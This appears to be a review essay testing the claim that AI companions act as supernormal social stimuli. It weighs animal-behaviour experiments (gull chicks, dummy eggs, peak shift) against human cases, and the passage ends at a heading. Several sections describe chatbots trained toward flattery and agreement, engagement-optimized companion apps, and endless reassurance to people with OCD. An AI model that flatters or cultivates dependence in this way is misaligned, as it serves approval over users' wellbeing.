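# AI companions as supernormal social stimuli: the evidence from animal behaviour and food science

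## The claim that AI companions are supernormal stimuli

A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated or artificial version of a signal that draws a stronger response than the natural signal. The idea comes from ethology, the study of animal behaviour. In the best-known example, which the Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen popularised, a nesting bird leaves its own eggs and tries to sit on a painted plaster egg as big as itself. Several psychologists, biologists and computer scientists have suggested that some chatbots affect human sociability much as the plaster egg affects the bird.

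*Cuddling up to the computer*, in the Otago Daily Times, describes Derek, a young American who created an AI companion after a break-up during the pandemic and was soon talking with it for 12 hours a day. "He is available 24 hours, and we never quarrel," Derek told the researcher James Muldoon, who interviewed him for a book. Twelve hours a day is extreme, but *The imaginary nature of human-AI relationships* reports that other users also often describe their companions as always available, consistently responsive, and free of moods and betrayals. Not every system actually has these qualities. Still, no human friend can match that description, just as no oystercatcher can lay an egg as big as itself.

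### Where the comparison comes from

The psychologist Deirdre Barrett applied Tinbergen's idea to people at length in the 2010 book *Supernormal Stimuli*. Barrett wrote in The Scientist that the book is about instincts for food, sex and territorial protection. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks addressed a subject closer to chatbots in *Artificial Intimacy* (2021), arguing that existing AI systems can learn and exploit human social needs.

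*Fasten your seatbelt* (Søgaard, Lehmann and colleagues, 2023), a newspaper essay by five Danish professors published in May 2023, opens with the companion app Replika and with My AI, a chatbot that Snapchat had just released. To explain how anyone could grow attached to such a program, the professors cite songbirds that prefer large, colourful eggs, and later the food industry's "bliss point", the mix of salt, sugar and fat that gives the most pleasure. They worry mainly about influence. They argue that a company whose chatbot has won someone's trust can steer that person's purchases and votes more easily than an advertiser can.

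In March 2025, the education researcher Punya Mishra called chatbots "perhaps the most sophisticated supernormal stimulus yet created", which has become the most quoted wording of the comparison. Mishra argued that they exaggerate "unconditional positive regard, endless patience, and perfect attentiveness", without the friction of a real relationship. A second essay that month, *Irresistible by Design*, applied the argument to AI companions and compared them to junk food. By late April, Mishra and Warr (2025) had dropped the "perhaps" in *Engineered for Attachment*, which described artificial intimacy as a deliberate corporate strategy and cited a Wall Street Journal investigation of Meta's chatbots. These essays rest on analogy, press reports and accounts of product design. None of them measures whether people respond more strongly to a chatbot than to another person, as they would if chatbots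 were supernormal stimuli.

Other writers have proposed related ideas. In *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'*, Pat Pataranutaporn and Robert Mahari argue that public concern about AI focuses too much on subversion and too little on seduction. According to the HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects", meaning that they combine instant access, steady affirmation and little risk of rejection with replies that fit the individual user. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) quotes Yutong Zhang, who led a large study of Character.AI users, as calling AI companionship a "social snack", if not outright junk food.

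The most careful version of the claim comes from psychiatry and is much narrower. In *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) propose that a chatbot can be a supernormal stimulus for reassurance. A person with obsessive–compulsive disorder may repeatedly ask a relative whether the door is locked. The relative hesitates, and after two or three rounds gets tired and stops answering. A chatbot answers at once, often with few signs of doubt, and will rephrase its answer for as long as the person keeps asking. Zaboski and colleagues say the label fits only if the chatbot's reassurance is faster, more certain, better fitted to the particular fear and more repeatable than a human's, and if any effect on the patient comes from those properties rather than from the fact that a machine replied. They present this as a hypothesis, and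 no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens the learning on which treatment depends.

### What an AI companion is, and how many people use one

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, define an AI companion as any AI system that provides companionship for a human, whatever its designer intended. The definition therefore covers both products sold as companions and general assistants that people use for company. The system need only appear supportive and caring to the user, regardless of what, if anything, it experiences.

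Replika, Character.AI, Kindroid and Nomi are dedicated companion products, and their makers market them openly as such. According to *Beyond humanism*, Replika's website offers "The AI companion who cares", and Nomi's offers "authentic, enduring relationships of any kind". Character.AI users browse characters that other people have made, including romantic partners, fictional heroes, mentors and therapists, or create their own by giving a name, a personality and some rules of behaviour. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general assistants built to answer questions and help with work, but people also talk to them about a bad day or a failing marriage.

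The best recent figures on this split come from a UK survey in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). Before an experiment began, the researchers asked a census-matched sample of 2,028 adults about their habits. About 4% turned to AI every day for emotional support, company or social contact, 8% did so every week, and a third (33%) had done so at least once in the previous year. Of these users, 68% had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a system designed for companionship. Younger people and heavy users of AI were the most likely to use it in these ways. The 33% includes everything from one conversation after an argument to a daily habit, so the weekly and daily figures are a better guide to how many people have anything resembling a relationship with AI.

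Common Sense Media estimated in 2025 that 52% of American teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month (cited by Knox and colleagues). The market for dedicated companion apps is smaller than the market for assistants but still large. The Economist, in *A new industry of AI companions is emerging*, reported that Character.AI alone had 20 million monthly users and that hundreds of new apps had launched. *How Do Fans Use AI Social Chatbots?* reports that the number of companion chatbots grew by 700% between 2022 and 2025. *Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review, reports that users of companion chatbots spend nearly four times as long with them as users of other chatbots such as ChatGPT do, and that about half of Replika's users describe a romantic relationship with the avatar they created.

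Survey answers probably understate how much people use chatbots for companionship. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. When asked their main reason for using it, 11.8% chose companionship, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when describing their relationship with their chatbot in their own words. Of the 237 participants who shared their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. Some of this was role-play, where a "boyfriend" may be only a character in a story. Still, many people who come to a chatbot for entertainment seem to end up treating it as company.

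If the great majority of users confide in a general assistant, as these numbers suggest, then an argument about companies that deliberately engineer intimacy covers only a minority of cases. For it to cover the rest, something in how developers make ordinary assistants would also have to push them toward intimacy, and the usual candidate is preference training.

### Preference training in outline

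A language model starts out as a program that predicts the next piece of text, and at that stage it is a poor conversation partner. To turn it into a chatbot, developers show people two or more answers to the same message and ask which is better. They use a large number of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would pick. They then adjust the chatbot over many rounds so that its answers score higher with the reward model. The chatbot comes to give answers that people tend to approve of, which are often clearer or more useful. But if raters also lean toward answers that agree with them or sound warm, the training rewards agreement and warmth too, even though nobody decided that it should.

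Raters usually judge a single answer or a short exchange. Kirk and colleagues see this as the root of the problem, because developers train models to win approval in brief, isolated interactions and people then use them for months. A rater who enjoys a compliment today cannot report how a year of compliments would affect them.

Preference training differs from two other processes that essays on the subject often treat as part of it. One is training for engagement, in which a company optimizes directly for how long or how often people chat. The makers of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot popular in China, have done this explicitly, as Knox and colleagues note, and Mishra and Warr quote an investor on Character.AI's board who praised the "magical data feedback loop" that comes from feeding user engagement back into a model. The other is adaptation to the individual. A chatbot's replies depend on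 what the user has written and on any notes saved from earlier chats, but the underlying model normally stays the same from one message to the next, and any training on ratings happened beforehand, mostly with ratings from other people. Mishra's claim that chatbots continually optimize their approach to each user in real time therefore overstates what ordinary systems do.

### The argument in five premises

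Put together, the case for treating AI companions as supernormal stimuli, and for regulating them accordingly, runs as follows.

1. Animals respond more strongly to some exaggerated signals than to the natural ones.
2. Human responses are open to the same effect, and this includes social responses such as trust, affection and the wish to confide.
3. Training on people's approval pushes chatbots toward exaggerated social signals, with more agreement, warmth and attention than a person would offer.
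4. People respond to the resulting chatbots more strongly than is good for them.
5. Measures that governments have used on comparable products, such as food, tobacco and gambling, can be carried over to AI companions.

Mishra's essays contain versions of the first four. Mishra mentions the fifth only in passing, remarking that societies have not managed to regulate junk food adequately either.

Each premise could be false even if the others are true. The first might hold for egg size in a few birds and little else. Even if it holds widely, the second needs separate evidence, because a result about brooding birds is at most a reason to look for something similar in people. Brooks, quoted in Built In's *Love in the Age of AI*, thinks the human response is close to automatic: "Anything we can talk to, we treat it like a human." Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, predicts that the mind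 will treat fluent, responsive conversation as evidence of a person even when users know they are talking to software, because until recently only living people could produce it. Yet evolved reactions to a humanlike machine need not be friendly. Lim, Yong and Tan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Fundamental Motives, and Evolutionary Mismatch*, argue that people may also see AI as a stranger from outside the group and regard it with suspicion. They cite economic games in which players gave less to machines than to humans.

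The third premise depends on what raters reward and on how developers respond. A company that notices its chatbot flattering people can train it to flatter less. Zaboski and colleagues concede that it is an empirical question whether a particular product has the troublesome properties in their hypothesis at a particular time. Approval also may not keep rising as a chatbot gets warmer. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, users preferred moderately relationship-seeking models to the most intense ones.

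The fourth premise makes two claims, that the response is unusually strong and that it does harm. Testing the first requires comparing chatbots with people, because comparing one chatbot with another doesn't show how either measures up to the natural signal. Such comparisons are scarce. In one study that the HBS AI Institute describes, Replika users rated their companion as closer than every human relationship except a family member. The result is striking, but these users had chosen the app and kept using it, and they still rated the family member as closer. On harm, Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots which concluded that the evidence falls short of showing true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Some people also hardly respond to the supposed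 stimulus. In *My Friend the Chatbot* (2024), an essay for Quillette, Brooks takes the junk-food comparison seriously and grants that virtual friends provide "at least partial nourishment", but reports never having yearned to chat with one. Brooks missed the element of surprise and found no thrill in guaranteed validation.

The fifth premise is the least tied to biology. If AI companions harm many users, a government has reason to act whether or not the harm resembles a bird sitting on a plaster egg. Governments passed gambling laws without an ethologist's explanation of slot machines. A chatbot could also be a supernormal stimulus in the strict sense and still be hard to regulate like food or tobacco, because legislators can write a limit on sodium or nicotine far more easily than one on a chatbot's warmth.

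## Supernormal stimuli in animals

Early ethologists found that many animal responses depend on only a few features of whatever triggers them. Niko Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, called these features sign stimuli. A male three-spined stickleback, for example, has a red belly in the breeding season and attacks other males that enter its territory. When Tinbergen and a colleague placed model fish in more than 20 territories, the owners attacked crude models with red undersides much more fiercely than lifelike models without any red. Similarly, the ornithologist David Lack found that a robin defending its territory would attack a loose tuft of red breast feathers but ignore a whole stuffed young robin with a brown breast.

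If an animal responds to a few features and ignores the rest, an experimenter can build an object in which those features are stronger than in any real animal.

### Gull chicks and the striped rod

An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch near the tip of the lower half. A newly hatched chick pecks at the bill, and the parent then brings up food. In 1937 the German ornithologist Friedrich Goethe showed two chicks a pair of stuffed gull heads, one with a natural bill and one with the patch painted yellow. According to Tinbergen, the chicks pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the one without it.

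In a 1950 paper, Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck presented newly hatched gull chicks with model heads, each slightly altered, and counted the pecks. Models with long, narrow bills drew more pecks than normal ones. The most effective object was a long, thin, pointed red rod with three white stripes just behind the point, though it hardly looked like a gull. Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test this result statistically.

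Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, repeated the comparison with a closely related species on Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel. In one experiment, 31 incubator-hatched chicks pecked at the rod an average of 21.7 times in 30 seconds, compared with 17.1 times at a flat card model of an adult's head. In another experiment, with 22 chicks, Ross-Smith showed which features of the rod mattered by adding them to the card head one at a time.

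| Model | Average pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 10.4 |
| Head with a thin bill | 10.5 |
| Head with a long bill | 11.1 |
| Head with a red bill | 13.9 |
| Head with three white stripes on the bill | 17.1 |
| Striped red rod | 20.9 |

This time the rod drew twice as many pecks as the ordinary head. Most of the difference came from the white stripes, which no gull has on its bill. Length and thinness had almost no effect on their own. The separate gains from the four features total about 11 pecks, close to the rod's actual lead of 10.5. This fits Tinbergen's older idea that the effects of different sign stimuli add up.

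In a third experiment, however, again with 22 chicks, the rod drew 22.0 pecks and the ordinary head 20.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. The other four models each had three of the rod's four features, and Ross-Smith suspects that seeing so many attractive objects made the chicks peck more at everything. If so, the advantage of a supernormal stimulus depends partly on what else the animal has just seen.

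Making the rod thicker increased pecking only up to a point. Ross-Smith tried seven thicknesses on 54 chicks. Pecking rose from 13.3 at 1 mm to 18.6 at 3 mm and 4.5 mm, then fell to 15.7 at 12 mm. Most chicks also preferred stripes 2 or 3 mm wide to narrower ones, and stripes along the whole rod generally worked no better than three at the end. The best thickness differs between species. Hailman tested laughing gulls with a similar set of model bills in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, and they favoured a rod about 9 mm across.

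Nobody is sure why the rod works. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a chick crouching in the nest first sees its parent's bill from below, so the red patch looks long and thin. Ross-Smith tested this with a model of the underside of the head, but it drew no more pecks than a side view. The rod may look like food instead. Gulls feed their young chicks reddish, segmented worms, and an earlier study found that chicks peeped at model heads but were relatively quiet when they pecked at rods, as if they did not take the rod for a parent. Ross-Smith found some support for this explanation but could not rule out that the preference is a by-product of the chick's nervous system. If the rod does resemble food, one of the most famous examples of a supernormal social signal is actually a supernormal food signal.

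### How the red-patch experiment changed in the retelling

In his other well-known gull experiment, Tinbergen tested whether chicks prefer a red patch to patches of other colours. In the original data, which he published in Dutch in 1948, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, though later writers often cite the experiment as proof that chicks prefer red.

Tinbergen later attributed this to a flaw in the design, as ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) explain in *Tinbergen revisited*. He had presented the red-patched model more often than any other, so he adjusted the figures to correct for it. His later accounts described an experiment he never carried out, in which the chicks had seen every model equally often.

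Carel ten Cate, a biologist at Leiden University, also traced the changes in a separate historical paper and considered whether Tinbergen's expectations influenced how he retold the study. Machteld (2013) reproduces the paper's abstract. A news story in Nature, quoted in *Taking science on faith* (2009), compared the experiment to an anecdote that grew a little more legendary with each telling. Ten Cate said of the changes that "a lot of small steps make a big one", in a news report reposted by *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*.

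Ten Cate and colleagues then ran both versions of the experiment with replicas of the original models. When they showed the red patch more often than the others, as Tinbergen had done, it was again not the favourite. When they showed every model equally often, red came first and the order of the rest stayed the same. The chicks had lost interest in the model they saw most. Tinbergen's guess was right, but he had reported it as an experimental result.

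In the 1948 data, the chicks pecked more at an unnatural black patch than at the natural red one because they had seen too much of the red one, which makes the data look like evidence of a supernormal stimulus. Any experiment that compares a familiar signal with an unfamiliar one runs the same risk. The re-examination does not affect the results for the striped rod, which Ross-Smith tested separately and showed to each chick only once per experiment.

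### Oversized and over-marked eggs

Ethologists also offered false eggs to nesting birds, most famously giant ones. Ross-Smith lists herring gulls, oystercatchers, greylag geese and pied flycatchers among the species that have shown supernormal responses to particular sizes or colours of egg.

The results depend heavily on which feature the experimenter changes. Tinbergen found that the shape of an egg mattered to herring gulls but its colour hardly did. They accepted blue, yellow, black and white eggs equally well. Red was the exception, because gulls throw red objects out of the nest. When Tinbergen gave a gull a red wooden egg of normal shape, the shape repeatedly prompted the bird to start sitting on it, but the colour then made it break off and peck at the egg.

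Later researchers used a more sensitive test, giving gulls a choice between two grey dummy eggs on the rim of the nest. *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, by Ghirlanda and Enquist, reports that the gulls consistently chose the lighter egg, except that they did not reliably prefer pure white to darker shades. In a 1937 experiment, ringed plovers preferred dummies with black speckles on white to their own eggs, which have dark brown speckles on light brown. Ghirlanda and Enquist think the stronger markings made the dummies stand out more from the sand or gravel of the nest. The experimenters tried only that one kind of dummy, so no one knows whether bolder markings would have worked even better, or at what point the preference would have ended.

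*Egg discrimination along a gradient of natural variation in eggshell coloration* looked at birds that must decide whether an egg is foreign because other species lay in their nests. Along the natural range of eggshell colours, these hosts accepted blue-green eggs and rejected brown ones, regardless of how much the egg differed from their own. Their responses did not vary along an artificial range from green to purple, so they showed a one-sided preference only for the kind of variation found in real eggs.

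### Generalization and peak shift

Experimental psychologists found a similar effect in trained animals. An animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus also responds, usually less strongly, to similar ones, which psychologists call generalization. If a pigeon gets food for pecking at a yellowish-green light, it will also peck at lights that are slightly greener or yellower. A graph of its pecking against the colour of the light is called a generalization gradient, and it usually peaks at or near the rewarded colour.

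The top of the hump can move if the pigeon also learns that a second colour brings no food. In a 1959 experiment that Ghirlanda and Enquist discuss, H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at light of 550 nanometres but not at light of a nearby wavelength. When Hanson later tested them on a range of colours, they pecked most at one that had never earned them food, a little past 550 nanometres on the side away from the unrewarded colour. This effect, called peak shift, was larger when the two training colours were closer together, and it did not occur in pigeons trained on the rewarded colour alone.

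The best-known explanation comes from the psychologists Kenneth Spence and Clark Hull. In their account, rewards build up a tendency to respond (excitation), which is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and fades on either side. Unrewarded trials build up a tendency to hold back (inhibition), centred on the unrewarded stimulus. They treated the animal's response as excitation minus inhibition.

Some made-up numbers show how this moves the peak. Let x be the position of a stimulus along some dimension, such as colour. Put the rewarded stimulus at 0 and the unrewarded one at −1, and make the tendency to hold back 60% as strong as the tendency to respond:

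Response = exp(−x²/2) − 0.6 · exp(−(x + 1)²/2)

| Position of stimulus (x) | Excitation | Inhibition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (unrewarded) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 0 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The response is strongest near x = 0.35. The excitation curve is almost flat around its top, so excitation falls by only 0.06 between x = 0 and x = 0.35. The inhibition curve is steeper over that range, so inhibition falls by 0.12 and the response rises from 0.64 to 0.70.

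That is a gain of only about 10%. The response falls back to its level at the rewarded stimulus by x = 0.7, and is a fifth of that level at x = 2. If the unrewarded stimulus is much further away, at −3, the peak moves by only about 0.02, which matches Hanson's finding that distant training colours produce little shift. *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution* (Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj, 2005) likewise describes peak shift as a "directional, but limited" preference.

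Peak shift can also be weak. In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, Strang and Muth (2023) taught bumblebees that artificial flowers of one colour held sugar water and those of another held plain water, then let them choose among six colours ranging from green to blue. The bees visited a colour just past the rewarded one about as often as the rewarded colour itself, so the peak in their responses had broadened in the expected direction without clearly moving. Bees that received a drop of sugar water shortly before the test showed even less of a shift.

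Peak shift can affect social preferences too. Young zebra finches learn what each sex looks like from their parents. As adults, males prefer females whose beaks differ from their father's even more than their mother's did. The arithmetic behind peak shift doesn't depend on the learner being an animal, so a reward model, which learns from preferred and rejected answers, could in principle show a similar shift.

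Subtracting one bell-shaped curve from another cannot produce a gradient that keeps rising, however, so it cannot explain every case. In a 1975 experiment that Ghirlanda and Enquist cite, rats learned to respond to noise at one of two volumes, 78 or 87 decibels, and not at the other. Rats rewarded at the higher volume kept responding more as the noise got louder, and those rewarded at the lower volume kept responding more as it got quieter.

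Ghirlanda and Enquist explain the difference by looking at the animal's sense organs. They represent a stimulus by how strongly it activates each receptor cell, on a scale from 0 to 1. To measure how far two stimuli overlap, they multiply the two activation levels in each cell and add up the results. They then predict that an animal will respond most to the stimulus with the largest value of

(overlap with the rewarded stimulus) − (overlap with the unrewarded stimulus)

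Suppose a rewarded noise activates a sensory cell to 0.5 and an unrewarded noise activates it to 0.2. If a new noise activates the cell to level s, the predicted response depends on the difference 0.5s − 0.2s, or 0.3s. A louder noise makes s larger, so the predicted response keeps rising until the cell reaches its maximum activation. If the quieter noise is the rewarded one, the sign reverses and the response rises as the noise gets quieter. With colour, a change in wavelength activates some cells more and others less, so the difference rises to a peak and then falls. On this account, how far an animal's preference extends depends partly on how its senses register the feature.

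### Why natural selection may not set a limit

Ross-Smith's incubator-hatched chicks had never seen a parent, so past rewards cannot explain why they pecked so much at the rod. For inborn preferences, natural selection has to do what training does in the laboratory. Staddon (1975) argued in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli* that selection often acts on one side only.

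Suppose, for example, that undersized eggs seldom hatch, so birds willing to sit on them raise fewer young. Selection will then favour birds that prefer larger eggs. A preference for enormous eggs would be just as harmful, because a bird that left its own clutch to sit on a giant plaster egg would raise no young. But no such egg ever appeared in an ancestor's nest, so selection never acted against that preference. A tendency to choose the bigger egg therefore works well unless an ethologist adds an oversized artificial one.

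By this argument, a preference can extend beyond anything found in nature, but any particular preference may not. If an extreme stimulus never occurred, selection neither favoured nor opposed a strong response to it. Beyond the natural range, the response could rise, level off or collapse, depending on how the animal's senses and nervous system work.

Experiments have found that some animals prefer traits their own species lacks. Female least auklets, a small seabird, prefer males with artificial crests, although males of their species have none. Ross-Smith, who reviews this work, describes two ways such preferences could arise. They may be accidents of a sensory system that evolved to handle a narrower set of signals, and stay hidden until a new stimulus triggers them. Or they may come from another part of the animal's life, such as feeding. Females of several fish species prefer red in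 a mate, even in species whose males are not red, possibly because red is a sign of nutritious food.

Real signals also have drawbacks that an experimenter's model does not have. White stripes on a parent's bill would make its chicks peck harder, but Ross-Smith points out that this might not help them. Pecking takes energy, and a chick fixated on the bill could be slow to notice the food.

### Open-ended and peaked preferences

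Biologists call a preference open-ended if the response keeps rising to the end of the range they test. If the response is strongest somewhere in the middle, the preference is closed, or peaked. Gull chicks have a peaked preference for the thickness of the rod. To distinguish the two kinds, an experimenter has to offer a series of objects rather than just two, because an animal that picks the larger of two may still reject one larger than either.

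*Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* (Bose, Windorfer and colleagues, 2020) tested the shell preferences of a small cichlid fish from Lake Tanganyika that shelters and breeds in empty snail shells. In nature, longer shells are also wider and have bigger openings, so it is hard to tell which feature the fish care about. The researchers scanned a shell and 3D-printed copies that differed in overall size, length, opening width, or damage such as holes. They divided 80 fish into four groups, one for each feature. Each fish had 20 hours to settle on one of seven shells, and most repeated the test four times.

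The fish had open-ended preferences for bigger shells, longer shells and wider openings. They also preferred undamaged shells, and damage mattered more to them than length or the width of the opening. But the printed shells varied in size only from three standard deviations below the wild average to three above it. The longest of the 113 wild shells that the researchers had measured was 60 mm, almost exactly three standard deviations above the average, so the biggest printed shell was about as big as the biggest real one. The study shows that preference keeps rising to the edge of the natural range, but it didn't test larger shells, and a much bigger one might not appeal to a fish 3 cm long. A shell is also a shelter rather than a signal, so the fish may have had good practical reasons to want a large one.

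Some preferences depend on proportion rather than size. Nestling thrushes stretch their open beaks towards a parent's head, and Tinbergen used cardboard models to find out what they recognise as a head. A 1 cm head drew more gaping than a 3 cm head when the body was 4 cm across, but the nestlings aimed at the larger head when the body was 8 cm across.

### When exaggerated signals fail

An exaggerated signal can change how hard an adult animal works. In *Families on the spot* (2009), biologists altered the size of the red bill spot on one bird in each pair of yellow-legged gulls. The partners of birds with enlarged spots put twice as much effort into feeding the chicks as other partners did. However, the spot seems to indicate a gull's condition, so the partners may have been responding normally to what looked like an excellent mate.

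Cuckoos are the standard natural example of a supernormal stimulus. A cuckoo chick hatches in another bird's nest, gets rid of the other eggs or chicks, and is then fed by birds much smaller than itself. The calls of one cuckoo chick stimulate a pair of reed warblers as much as the calls of a whole brood of their own. Red-winged blackbirds, which live in the Americas and do not normally raise common cuckoos, also brought more food when researchers played them cuckoo calls.

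Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, expected the same of barn swallows, which cuckoos only occasionally use as hosts. At nests in north-eastern China, they played the calls of swallow chicks, of cuckoo chicks raised by warblers and, in the final year, of a cuckoo chick raised by swallows, each for an hour. They also filmed an hour with no playback. Male swallows fed their chicks less during both kinds of cuckoo call than during swallow calls or no playback. Females fed less only during the calls of the warbler-raised cuckoos.

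The experiment has weaknesses. The cuckoo recordings were 3 to 6 decibels quieter than the swallow recordings, and the calls of the swallow-raised cuckoo all came from one chick, which the researchers recorded on a phone. But lower volume cannot easily explain why the males fed less than they did during silence. The silent hour always came first, so disturbance at the nest may explain some of that drop, though the researchers allowed for the order of the recordings in their analysis. At the very least, the calls did not have the effect they have on other species. Tian and colleagues suggest that cuckoo chicks have adapted their calls to their usual hosts, and that this adaptation can work against them in another bird's nest.

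Experience can also make animals less responsive to crude imitations. Tinbergen describes an experiment on another cichlid fish in which a male reared alone would court very simple models, even a silvery ball. Males reared with others of their species courted only live females and ignored every model, however accurate. Yet both would fight crude models of a rival male, so experience had made courtship highly selective without doing the same for fighting.

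These results support a limited version of the first premise of the argument about AI companions. Some exaggerated signals draw a stronger response than natural ones, but only on particular dimensions and usually within limits. Nobody could have predicted from the gull's response to the rod that a swallow would feed its chicks less on hearing a cuckoo, or that a thrush would prefer a smaller head. Anyone who proposes a new case, including one in people, therefore has to identify the feature that draws the response, test it at several strengths and compare it with the natural signal.

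## Applying supernormal stimuli and evolutionary mismatch to people

*Supernormal Stimuli* (Barrett, 2010) argues for extending Tinbergen's idea to people because they make their own supernormal stimuli and live among them, whereas a gull encounters a striped red rod only if a biologist brings one. This argument is stronger than the book's long list of examples.

### Barrett's case

Barrett argues that human instincts evolved when the things that satisfied them were rare, so responding strongly to any sign of them was usually beneficial. Manufacturers can now produce those signs in any quantity and at almost any strength. The Harvard Gazette's *Playing on our instincts* (2010) explains that animals return to natural stimuli when they leave the laboratory, but people have no such environment to return to.

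Barrett's best evidence comes from toys. In an interview with Rorotoko, she describes how the teddy bear changed over a century. Early teddies had the low forehead and long snout of a real bear, but later ones had larger foreheads and shorter snouts, which made them look like infants. If babyish bears sell better, manufacturers will make more of them, even if nobody has a theory about why.

When researchers then offered children a choice of bears, four-year-olds chose the adult-looking bear almost two and a half times as often as the babyish one, but children aged six to eight were three times as likely to choose the babyish one. Barrett argues that very young children need to attach to adults and gain nothing from attaching to a baby, so a baby's features appeal only to people old enough to look after one. A general liking for cute things would not predict this change with age. The studies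 show that people respond to infantile features, and the history of the toy shows that makers exaggerate them. But none of the studies compared a teddy with a baby, so this evidence doesn't show that people respond more strongly to exaggerated features than to natural ones.

Two of the book's other examples come closer to AI companions. Barrett asks why so many people watch the sitcom *Friends* instead of going out with their own friends, and why anyone would "feed" a plastic Pocket Pet while neglecting real duties. She also uses the same idea to explain obesity, pornography, war and the atomic bomb, which is a very wide range for one idea. She grants that supernormal stimuli don't always cause problems, and she thinks that people, unlike a bird sitting on a plaster egg, can notice what they are responding to and stop. She also says that people learn to enjoy whatever they are used to, whether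 friends dropping by or a sitcom's laugh track. If so, much of the response comes from habit, and the laugh track is less like the gull's rod than the comparison implies.

### What critics object to

In *Curb Your Darwinism*, a review of Barrett's book, Poe accepts that some instincts fit badly with modern life but complains that Barrett presents hypotheses as settled. Biologists can observe antibiotics selecting for resistant bacteria in a hospital, but nobody can observe the savannah where human instincts are supposed to have formed, and nobody has found the brain wiring for most of those instincts. Some human preferences do seem to arise without direct experience. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* cites research in which children who had never been to a tropical savannah looked at photographs of various landscapes and chose savannah as the best place to live or visit.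 This finding is suggestive, but each proposed instinct needs its own evidence.

Two Belgian scholars made a deeper objection in 2010. They pointed out that most evolutionary psychologists had borrowed the idea of supernormal stimuli in the form that Tinbergen and Konrad Lorenz gave it in the early days of ethology, as part of a larger theory. In that theory, a sign stimulus activates an animal's innate releasing mechanism, which sets off a fixed action pattern, a stereotyped sequence of movements. Ethologists have since discarded most of this theory, but anyone who says that a product "hijacks" an instinct still relies on it.

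The concept of a supernormal stimulus doesn't require an innate lock-and-key mechanism. Generalization gradients and peak shift can account for many of the same results, and they apply to learned preferences as well as inborn ones. Lorenz accepted that some signals, such as the colour patterns of flags, could work like releasers even though people have to learn the response. But without an innate mechanism, there is no reason to think an exaggerated stimulus will automatically produce a stronger response. The response depends on what a person has learned and on the shape of the generalization gradient, so researchers have to measure it.

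The critics also argued that exploiting a bias in a cultural species differs substantially from exploiting one in other animals. A gull cannot warn other gulls about the rod, whereas people pass on warnings about gambling, ration their children's sweets and mock one another for talking to machines. Culture can also strengthen a response, by making a product fashionable or teaching people to want it. People also create the exaggerated stimuli themselves, usually because someone gains from it, so an account of the product needs to cover the seller as well as the buyer.

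Their main example was overeating sweet and fatty food, which they used because everyone else did. They conceded in a note that it may not illustrate supernormal stimulation very well. People may overeat such food because of how the body controls appetite, not because they prefer it for being sweeter or fatter.

### Criteria for a human case

These objections suggest that a claim about people should meet four conditions.

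1. There is an identifiable natural signal that draws a known response.
2. The product exceeds that signal on a dimension that someone can measure, such as size, sweetness or speed.
3. People respond more strongly to the product than to the natural signal, and researchers have measured the response separately from the excess.
4. The stronger response costs people something, or no longer achieves what it achieved with the natural signal.

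A product that meets the first three is a supernormal stimulus. The cost decides whether anyone should worry about it.

The separate measurement matters because a definition that mentions only the response is circular. *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, a 2007 animal study, for example, defines a supernormal stimulus as one that controls behaviour more effectively than natural stimuli do. Suppose someone explains heavy soda drinking by calling soda a supernormal stimulus, then cites the heavy drinking as proof that it is one. No observation could count against that explanation. The obesity researcher David Ludwig has made a similar complaint about the word "hyperpalatable". Likewise, if someone talks to a chatbot for 12 hours a day, calling the chatbot a supernormal stimulus explains those hours only if there is other evidence that it is one.

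The sweetness study also suggests a way to identify a supernormal stimulus without relying on how people respond to it. It argues that most mammals' sweet taste receptors evolved where sugar was scarce, and the sugar in a drink can be measured directly. However, the study compared sweetness with cocaine, not with fruit, so its suggestion that sweet drinks are supernormal stimuli remained speculation. Tian and colleagues did better by using their cuckoo recordings to test a prediction about the swallows, which turned out to be wrong.

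### Evolutionary mismatch is a different claim

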